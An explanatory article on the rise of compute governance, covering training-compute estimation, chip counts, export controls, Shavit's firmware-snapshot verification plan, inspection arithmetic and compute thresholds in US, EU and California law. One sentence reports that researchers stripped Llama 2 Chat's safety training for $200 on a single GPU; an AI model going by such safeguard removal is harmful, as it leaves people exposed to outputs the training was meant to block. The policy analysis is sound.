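# The Rise of Compute Governance as a Research Field, 2022 to 2025

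## How AI training compute was measured, and who began to study its governance

Compute governance is the study of how governments and others could oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing power used to train and run it. Researchers focused on computing power because it is the most physical thing an AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while the specialised chips come from a few manufacturers and sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. At the start of 2022 only a few people worked on the subject. By 2025 the field had a body of theory, several technical designs and some influence on American and European law. Work on measurement came first, since a rule about computing power is of little use until someone can work out how much a given model used.

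Researchers in the field call computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work and, because the abbreviations are similar, is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The relevant chips are data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100, which performs around 10^15 (one quadrillion) operations per second and has fast links to other chips, so that thousands can work on one job.

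That job is a training run. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Over weeks or months, the chips process text split into word fragments called tokens, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The model's capability depends on both compute and method. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and it improves as researchers find better model designs and training methods.

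### Two ways to estimate a training run

Some developers publish how much compute they used to train a model. When they don't, outsiders can estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes both methods in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The guide traces them largely to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI.

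Counting operations starts from the arithmetic inside the model. For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, which produces the guess. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepMind's language model Chinchilla is a convenient example because *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives both inputs used to estimate its training compute. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

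6 × (7.0 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 17 days to do that much computation. The formula is approximate. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues gave its training compute as 5.76 × 10^23. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in that part.

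Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, all smaller than Gopher, to find how best to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. In one version of the experiment, they set nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest error. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute. Earlier advice had put most of any extra compute into size, so a tenfold budget meant a model 5.5 times as big trained on only 1.8 times as much text. By the new rule, Gopher was about four times too big and had been trained on about a quarter of the text it needed. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget but the corrected proportions. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and averaged 67.5% on the multi-subject exam MMLU, over seven points higher.

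So the same compute produced a better model, which is a simple example of algorithmic efficiency and was an early warning to anyone hoping to use FLOP as a measure of capability. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student at Harvard, used the model's name in the title of his plan for detecting forbidden training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla was a large training run of publicly known size, the kind an inspector would have to be able to detect.

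The hardware route ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips really reach. They lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical value for large runs at 30–50% and works through the case of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, an older chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation:

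2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI had not said which number format the chips used, and their peak speed depends on the format, so Epoch had to assume the most likely one for its estimate.

Epoch prefers to count operations when the necessary details are available, because estimates based on chip time usually assume a utilisation rate. For governance, chip time may well be the better measure. Usually only the developer knows how many tokens a model was trained on, whereas buying and running chips leaves purchase records and power bills that others could check.

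If a developer publishes too little for either route, Epoch can estimate compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to infer how much compute would explain the unknown model's results. Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within about 31, each with 90% probability. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. An error that size is tolerable on a chart covering seventy years of growth, but much less so if a legal duty begins at a particular number of FLOP.

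### Seventy years of training runs

Amodei and Hernandez had applied these methods to 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. In 2019 Girish Sastry and others at OpenAI added ten older papers and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. Policy analysts began using the 3.4-month figure. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated training costs from it and concluded that such growth could not continue.

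Fifteen systems is a small sample to base that on. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla recalls being frustrated by how unquantitative discussion of AI progress was. He says he and Pablo Villalobos started a list of about a hundred important papers, recording the size of each model and the resources used to train it. The list grew into a public dataset of 123 "milestone" systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, February 2022) analysed that dataset.

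The dataset generally included a system only if it learned from data, had experimental results and advanced the state of the art. The system also had to be notable in at least one way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. Citations take years to build up, so the selection of systems from 2020 onward was subjective. Each compute figure covers only the final training run, not the trial runs developers use to tune their settings, which papers often don't report.

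Sevilla and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date and fitted straight lines. The slope of each line gives the doubling time. If compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten per year, for example, it doubles about every 6 months (12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 0.6).

| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
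| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

(The paper's abstract rounds the first doubling time to 20 months and its conclusion has 18, probably from a rounded slope.)

Until about 2010, the compute used to train AI models grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth became more than three times as fast with the arrival of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend predicted, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo.

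Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. They included this uncertainty in their intervals by refitting the lines 1,000 times with each estimate randomly scaled between half and double its value. The intervals don't cover the choice of systems, and the dataset leans towards academic papers in English and towards large, recent models. The separate large-scale trend is the least certain result. The researchers first picked its members by eye and afterwards found a statistical cut-off that reproduced the choice, and they write that they are "not confident" in the distinction. Moving the cut-off changed the doubling time only a little, to between 10 and 12 months, but the trend is still fitted to only a couple of dozen points.

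They also checked the old OpenAI figure. When they grouped all their models together over roughly the same years, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Amodei and Hernandez had counted correctly, but over a short period in which a few huge projects pulled the average up. Lohn and Musser had extrapolated from that period.

Later data fit the faster trend better, and the slower growth among the largest models, which Sevilla and colleagues suspected might be noise, seems not to have lasted. By mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months, although this estimate covers a different set of models from Sevilla and colleagues' slower figure. The largest known training run in Epoch's mid-2026 summary was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times Chinchilla's. The thousand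 H100s that could train Chinchilla in 17 days would need about forty years to train Grok 4.

### Epoch and the count of the world's chips

The six people who wrote the trends paper later founded Epoch, now Epoch AI, with the software engineer Edu Roldán. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* presented the dataset as the group's work so far and listed compute governance among the topics it might take up. According to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the group began in April 2022 and soon had 13 staff and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had also funded Sevilla.

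Epoch later began to count the chips themselves, a method that does not depend on what developers disclose about their models. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

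Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the latest published single worldwide total in January 2026, putting cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total must be far larger by now, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that compute capacity was growing 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would pass 35 million around the end of 2026, though this figure is an extrapolation and not an Epoch estimate.

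The pace of new supply is better documented. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate had been about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both rates are for newly added chips, not the total stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports a doubling time of nine months, but for the performance of the leading individual AI supercomputers. Their performance grew about 2.6-fold a year because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold.

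Epoch estimates these counts from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its intervals span a factor of about two. It is most certain about Nvidia's chips and least certain about Amazon's Trainium chips. It counts chips on delivery, even if they haven't been installed yet, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Still, a factor of two for the world's chips is much less uncertainty than the factor of 31 for a single training run whose details were kept secret.

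### From export controls to a field

Tim Hwang argued in 2018, in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that hardware shapes how fast machine learning advances and where people can use it. A trade rule later changed the demand for such work, and good measurements alone would probably not have created a field.

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The main chip rule covered chips that reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a data rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same score but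 a slower link to other chips, and sold it in China until the department dropped the data rate criterion a year later.

The controls did not regulate what anybody trained, but they left officials with questions that few people had studied, such as which chips matter for training, how quickly a fixed limit goes out of date, and how anyone could tell where a chip had ended up. Many people thought the controls were about military hardware. In the June 2023 interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Lennart Heim, the second author of the trends paper, still had to explain that "those are not the chips which go on tanks or rockets" but the ones in data centres that train AI. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is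 presumably due partly to the controls and partly to the much larger spending of American companies.

Heim, a computer engineer, did some of the work on the trends paper during a 2021 summer fellowship at Stanford. Heim led the compute governance work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford, as Lawfare's *Lennart Heim* records. Sastry, who worked on the 2019 addendum, was the subject's main advocate at OpenAI. Later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) took up chip security and smuggling, the research organisation RAND studied mechanisms inside the chips, and a group at Oxford University worked on international agreements. Heim moved to RAND in 2024, led its compute team, and by spring 2026 was working independently. Heim's *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025)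 describes technical AI governance as having grown from a niche into a field with hundreds of practitioners, though that field covers much besides compute.

The group studying compute governance was small in its early years. The trends paper's acknowledgements include Sastry, Haydn Belfield, Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager, who all later worked with Heim on *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, the 2024 paper that set out the general case for governing AI through compute. Publication dates are a poor guide to who influenced whom in this group. Shavit's March 2023 paper cites *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* as concurrent work eleven months before it was published, so drafts must have been circulating by then.

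## Shavit's 2023 plan for detecting forbidden training runs

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether a particular company or country has followed a rule about large training runs, which estimates of compute can't show. It would let a government (the verifier) check what a company or another government (the prover) had trained, without seeing the prover's data or models. The design is meant to work even against a state's own hackers. Shavit assumes that the prover may want to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant. As in a financial audit, a refusal to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt.

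A permitted training run looks the same as a forbidden one from outside the data center, because both use the same chips and may differ only in their code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check which one a country is making. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone who holds a finished model can copy it without leaving a trace, so finding a forbidden run a month after it ended may be too late. A verifier could catch runs earlier by lowering its detection limit and sampling continuously.

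The rule could concern the amount of compute, the training data, the training method, the finished model's test scores, or a combination of these. For instance, a treaty might prohibit any code-writing model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP from scoring above a certain level on a hacking test.

### Snapshots on the chip

Large models don't fit into one chip's memory, so developers split the parameters, also called weights, among many chips. Each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model throughout the run. Shavit wants the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, to pause the chip and copy that piece at random moments, so that the prover can't prepare for them. In his worked examples, this happens about once every ten days. The prover keeps the copy, called a weight snapshot, in its own storage.

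The verifier receives only a hash of the snapshot. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find other data that produce the same string. A hash therefore commits the prover to a snapshot without revealing it. If inspectors later ask for the snapshot, only the real one will match. The firmware either stores the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

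The plan assumes that each chip runs the right firmware. The chip would have to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that log snapshots. Nvidia had already used firmware in a similar way to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Security researchers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections, so inspectors would supplement remote reports by examining some chips in person. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

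### The training transcript

A snapshot on its own is millions or billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. But a run's settings, including the random seed behind its starting weights, and the exact order of its training data almost completely determine its weights at any moment, and a different run is very unlikely to produce the same ones. So the prover has to keep a training transcript for every run, containing the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved along the way). For each hash that inspectors find on a chip, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to the hashed snapshot. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier knows what the chip was doing and can compare it with the rule.

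Repeating every run from start to finish would cost as much as the original training. Shavit borrows a cheaper method called proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a disputed model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *k* training steps apart. It starts from the first, Wᵢ, repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data, and gets its own version of the second, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. Then it tests whether

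‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights must be smaller than a tolerance ε. The test needs a tolerance because small irregularities in the hardware make even two identical runs produce different weights.

The two sides would do this on a small cluster of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. The prover first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real transcript into the cluster, which compares it with the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and outputs "passed" or "failed". The verifier can also run other checks there, such as testing the finished model, and never sees the data or the weights. The overhead comes mainly from chip time lost while saving snapshots, storage for those snapshots (possibly terabytes each) and compute for the repeated segments. Shavit doesn't estimate the total, but notes that provers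 would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips fine enough for efficient AI training. An international body could count the chips as they left those factories, follow them to their buyers, and keep a register of each chip's number and owner. The verifier would then draw chips from the register at random. An inspector visits the data centre, or the owner sends the servers to a neutral site, and the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the hashes and looks for tampering. A single chip with a single incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so the verifier only has to inspect enough chips to be likely to find one. Shavit's formula for that number is:

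s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
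- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also how soon after the end of a run the verifier wants to detect it.

A run needs H/(aT) chips to finish in T days. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part. The chip must also have logged a snapshot, and the chance that it logged at least one in Tm days is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). If x is the product of these chances, all s inspections in a period miss the run with probability (1 − x)^s. A run that lasts T/Tm periods escapes detection with probability (1 − x)^(s·T/Tm). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

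In a hypothetical case, a prover with 100,000 H100s trains a model of Chinchilla's size in 30 days. The verifier also works in 30-day periods and wants a 90% chance of detection, with 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. Shavit gives Chinchilla's training compute as 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, and an H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

chips involved = 5.76 × 10^23 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 222

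x = (222 ÷ 100,000) × (1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 0.0021

s = ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0021) ≈ 1,090

That is about 1,090 inspections a month, or 13,300 a year, to find one of 222 chips among 100,000.

At realistic utilisation, a run would occupy more chips and be easier to find than the 90% figure assumes. But snapshots from the first H FLOP can't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped at the limit, so the figure applies to runs of at least twice the limit. A slower run uses fewer chips but goes through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit calculates that even a run that takes a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

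He then applies the formula to the whole world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting any run of about 10^25 FLOP would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021, so the scale seems manageable, but the figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and the 232 inspectors don't include the people who would watch the factories or check the transcripts.

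### The same sum with today's chips

The chip stock Shavit imagined corresponds to 30 million H100-equivalents. The real stock has probably passed that, since Epoch AI's January 2026 total suggests somewhat over 35 million by the end of the year. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a higher figure of about 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025, which would raise the estimate to about 50 million. The table uses 40 million and keeps Shavit's other assumptions.

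| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | Share of world stock | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 386 | 0.001% | 3,060,000 | 3,060 |
| 10^25 | 3,860 | 0.01% | 306,000 | 306 |
| 10^26 | 38,600 | 0.1% | 30,600 | 31 |
| 10^27 | 386,000 | 1% | 3,040 | 3 |

If the stock were 35 or 50 million chips, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would require about 270 or 380 inspectors, respectively. The choice of limit affects the number of inspectors far more than the error in the chip count does.

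The number of inspections depends almost entirely on the share of the stock that a run uses. For small shares, the monthly number is about 2.4 divided by the share. The formula contains the stock only as a × C, its total compute per day, so many slow chips require the same number of inspections as fewer fast ones with the same total compute.

If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, enforcing a fixed limit will take more inspectors every year. A limit of 10^25 FLOP, which requires 306 inspectors, would require nearly 800 a year later. The largest runs get easier to find as long as they grow faster than the stock, and finding a run the size of Grok 4 would take only six inspectors. But as algorithms become more efficient, a limit meant to stop a particular dangerous capability would have to keep falling, to the levels in the table that require many more inspectors.

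### What the plan leaves unsolved

The formula gives the effort needed to find a snapshot. It assumes the verifier can then tell a true transcript from a forged one, which nobody knew how to do reliably in 2023. Proof of learning was designed against forgers who have only the finished model and the unordered data. In Shavit's plan, the prover also has the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Researchers had also already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method.

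Shavit formally defines the stricter procedure he needs, which he calls a proof of training transcript. It must accept true transcripts with high probability and finish within time J. Producing a substantially different transcript that reliably passes must take at least time F. A good procedure would have a small J and a very large F. Shavit leaves finding one to future work.

Shavit suggests two partial remedies. The firmware could log a hash of the settings and data at the start of a run, before anyone knows what the snapshots will contain. It isn't clear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the training data don't exist when the run starts. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. This might deter a cautious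 developer from cheating, but it wouldn't prove whether a determined one had cheated.

Older chips are another problem. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to locate them all. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, but their replacement helps only once the new chips have those features.

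AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish it from AI training. Until someone finds one, the verifier has to exempt some chips, and its guarantee covers only those that the prover agrees to have monitored. This seems to me the plan's largest concession, because such a guarantee is much weaker than one that covers every chip in a country.

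The plan would not detect small training runs or people adapting existing models on a few consumer graphics cards. Shavit accepts this because detecting them would require policing people's personal computers.

### Six layers of verification

Shavit's plan works only if the firmware, the transcript and the register all work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues tried to remove that dependence. Their study draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, and it covers the deployment of models as well as their training. They propose six layers of verification to check that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

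| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | States may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers check that declared work adds up to the measured total | Needs new sensors and probably trusted clusters |
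| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

The first layer is close to Shavit's firmware. The third keeps his method of rerunning segments but doesn't use the firmware. Sensors measure something like a data centre's power use, and the verifier uses the readings to estimate how much computing took place. The prover declares its workloads, the verifier reruns samples of them, and the declared work has to account for the estimated total. States could fit such sensors around chips already in use, which would ease the problem of older hardware.

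Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent and say that each, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. If two layers each missed 30% of violations independently, only 9% would get past both. But the network taps and the sensors both rely on small trusted clusters, so one flaw could weaken both. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to test for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs, much the same problem Shavit had left open two years earlier. They expect that cheaters could get around all three technical layers until there is substantial progress on such problems. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

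Experts disagree widely about the hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reported estimates for hardware-based verification between states that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The brief called compute one of the most promising ways to verify what AI developers do, but it drew on a roundtable that included Baker and Miles Brundage, another author of the six-layer study, so this is not independent support. It also noted that add-on power and network meters can't show what is happening inside a computation.

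### Chips that nobody has registered

Random inspection cannot catch chips that aren't on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten examined this weakness in *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026). They sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the six-layer study, by three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. The proposals covered the first task most fully. They conclude that the first two tasks stay workable as the compute needed for a violation falls, but finding hidden chips does not. Their confidence about the first task rests partly on inspectors being able to switch off a monitored facility as a last resort, which would stop a violation but would not verify what the chips are doing.

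Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hidden chips become hard to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. Satellite images usually show distinctive cooling equipment at larger data centres, but smaller ones look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. A state that deliberately hid a site would make detection harder, and they can't rule out hidden facilities of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

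Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors assumed a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that could be detected, would reach that limit in about 29 days at 40% of peak speed. It would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

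If factories tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of an agreement. With the world's AI compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a register of new chips alone would cover about 60% of it after one year and 85% after two. The older chips would still be in use, though, and a register started at the end of 2026 would leave around 40 million H100-equivalents to find by other means.

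## The 2024 case for governing AI through compute, and how training thresholds have held up

Inspecting chips is worthwhile only if compute is a sensible thing to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Sastry, Heim and colleagues in February 2024, made the general case that it is. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, GovAI, Cambridge and other institutions. They compared compute with the other things a developer needs and rated each on four properties.

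| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips, with power and cooling to match. It is excludable because two people can't use the same chip capacity at once, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The supply chain for compute is also concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

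The ratings are the authors' own judgements. The one for quantifiability refers to hardware, since anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Training thresholds depend instead on the FLOP used to train a particular model, and the methods for counting that are "not yet fully standardized", according to a footnote.

Most industries regulate products when people use them. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but they also argue for regulating its development, because they think rules on use alone would miss the worst risks. A copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, which makes it hard to find, and criminals or foreign states could run stolen copies. Training is easier to detect because it takes far more hardware.

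### What governments could do with compute

The paper groups its proposals under visibility (knowing who is developing what), allocation (influencing who gets to build what) and enforcement (making people follow the rules), with four mechanisms for each.

One visibility mechanism would require developers and cloud companies to report training runs above a certain size to a regulator, which could then ask for outside audits. The reports would attract spies, and an official who later joined a competing company could do damage just by remembering what they said.

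For allocation, the most ambitious idea is a compute reserve. A government, or several together, would buy most of the newest AI chips at market price and release them at a pace it chose. In the paper's example, the reserve reviews progress every six months. If AI is advancing slightly too fast for society to adapt, it fills half of each order and keeps the remaining chips for at least another six months, perhaps renting them out for non-AI work. A reserve would be expensive because stored chips lose value, and it would give a few officials power over a technical field. It also wouldn't affect existing chips and would slow algorithmic progress only indirectly.

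Cloud companies could handle some of the enforcement. A developer planning a large deployment on rented chips would first have to submit audit results, and the cloud company could cut off access after a violation. The regulator would set the conditions, since a company that rents out chips has a financial reason to be lenient. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of technical enforcement, which also includes limits built into chips, "highly speculative".

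The paper's nineteen authors didn't endorse these mechanisms as a package. They write that their views "vary significantly" on which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and they add in a first-page note that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also describes what could go wrong. Monitoring could expose private or commercially valuable information, and extra checks could slow economic growth. Central control over compute could help companies capture their regulator or help a government suppress dissent. The controls might also fail, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of a given capability. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's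 Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Tight restrictions also give people a stronger reason to smuggle chips, rent them elsewhere or build a separate supply chain.

The paper proposes five guardrails:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
- Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
- Use compute controls only for harms serious enough to justify prevention in advance.
- Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
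- Write safeguards into law, such as judicial review and whistleblower protection.

Regulators lose little at first by excluding small-scale computing, since only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. But as algorithms improve, small, unregulated computers will be capable of more. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest using the large, regulated clusters in the meantime to develop defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

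### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies already have much of the information a regulator would want. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks, like those in banking, on anyone who rents enough compute to train a frontier model. The companies would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers. Controls on cloud access are more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer rents and cut off access at any time.

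*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, extends the idea. Cloud companies would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and sometimes enforce the rules. They could do much of this without reading anyone's code or data. A company that bills by the chip-hour can calculate the most compute a customer could have used. For 10,000 H100s over 30 days, that is:

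10,000 × (8.64 × 10^19) × 30 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

So this customer can't have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Network traffic is another clue, since chips serving users constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips in a training run mostly read data stored nearby.

A customer could still split a training run between several cloud companies. And some of the largest developers, such as Google and xAI, train models in their own data centres, where no independent company stands between the developer and the chips.

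### Thresholds in law

Reporting duties and customer checks both need a cut-off. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using training compute as an "initial filter". A developer can estimate it before a run begins, outsiders can check it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Capability tests are better evidence of risk, but they require a trained model and take more work. Regulators would therefore use compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny and decide on safety measures after evaluating them.

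Lawmakers have used thresholds in roughly this way.

| Law or order | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Notify the government before training; share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents | Has applied to new models since August 2025 |
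| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Publish information about the model; report critical safety incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

The American order also required companies to report data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about 29 days to reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations, so the two limits are well matched.

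SB 53 is the clearest example of a threshold used as a filter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The threshold determines which companies have to take part, but little about what they must do.

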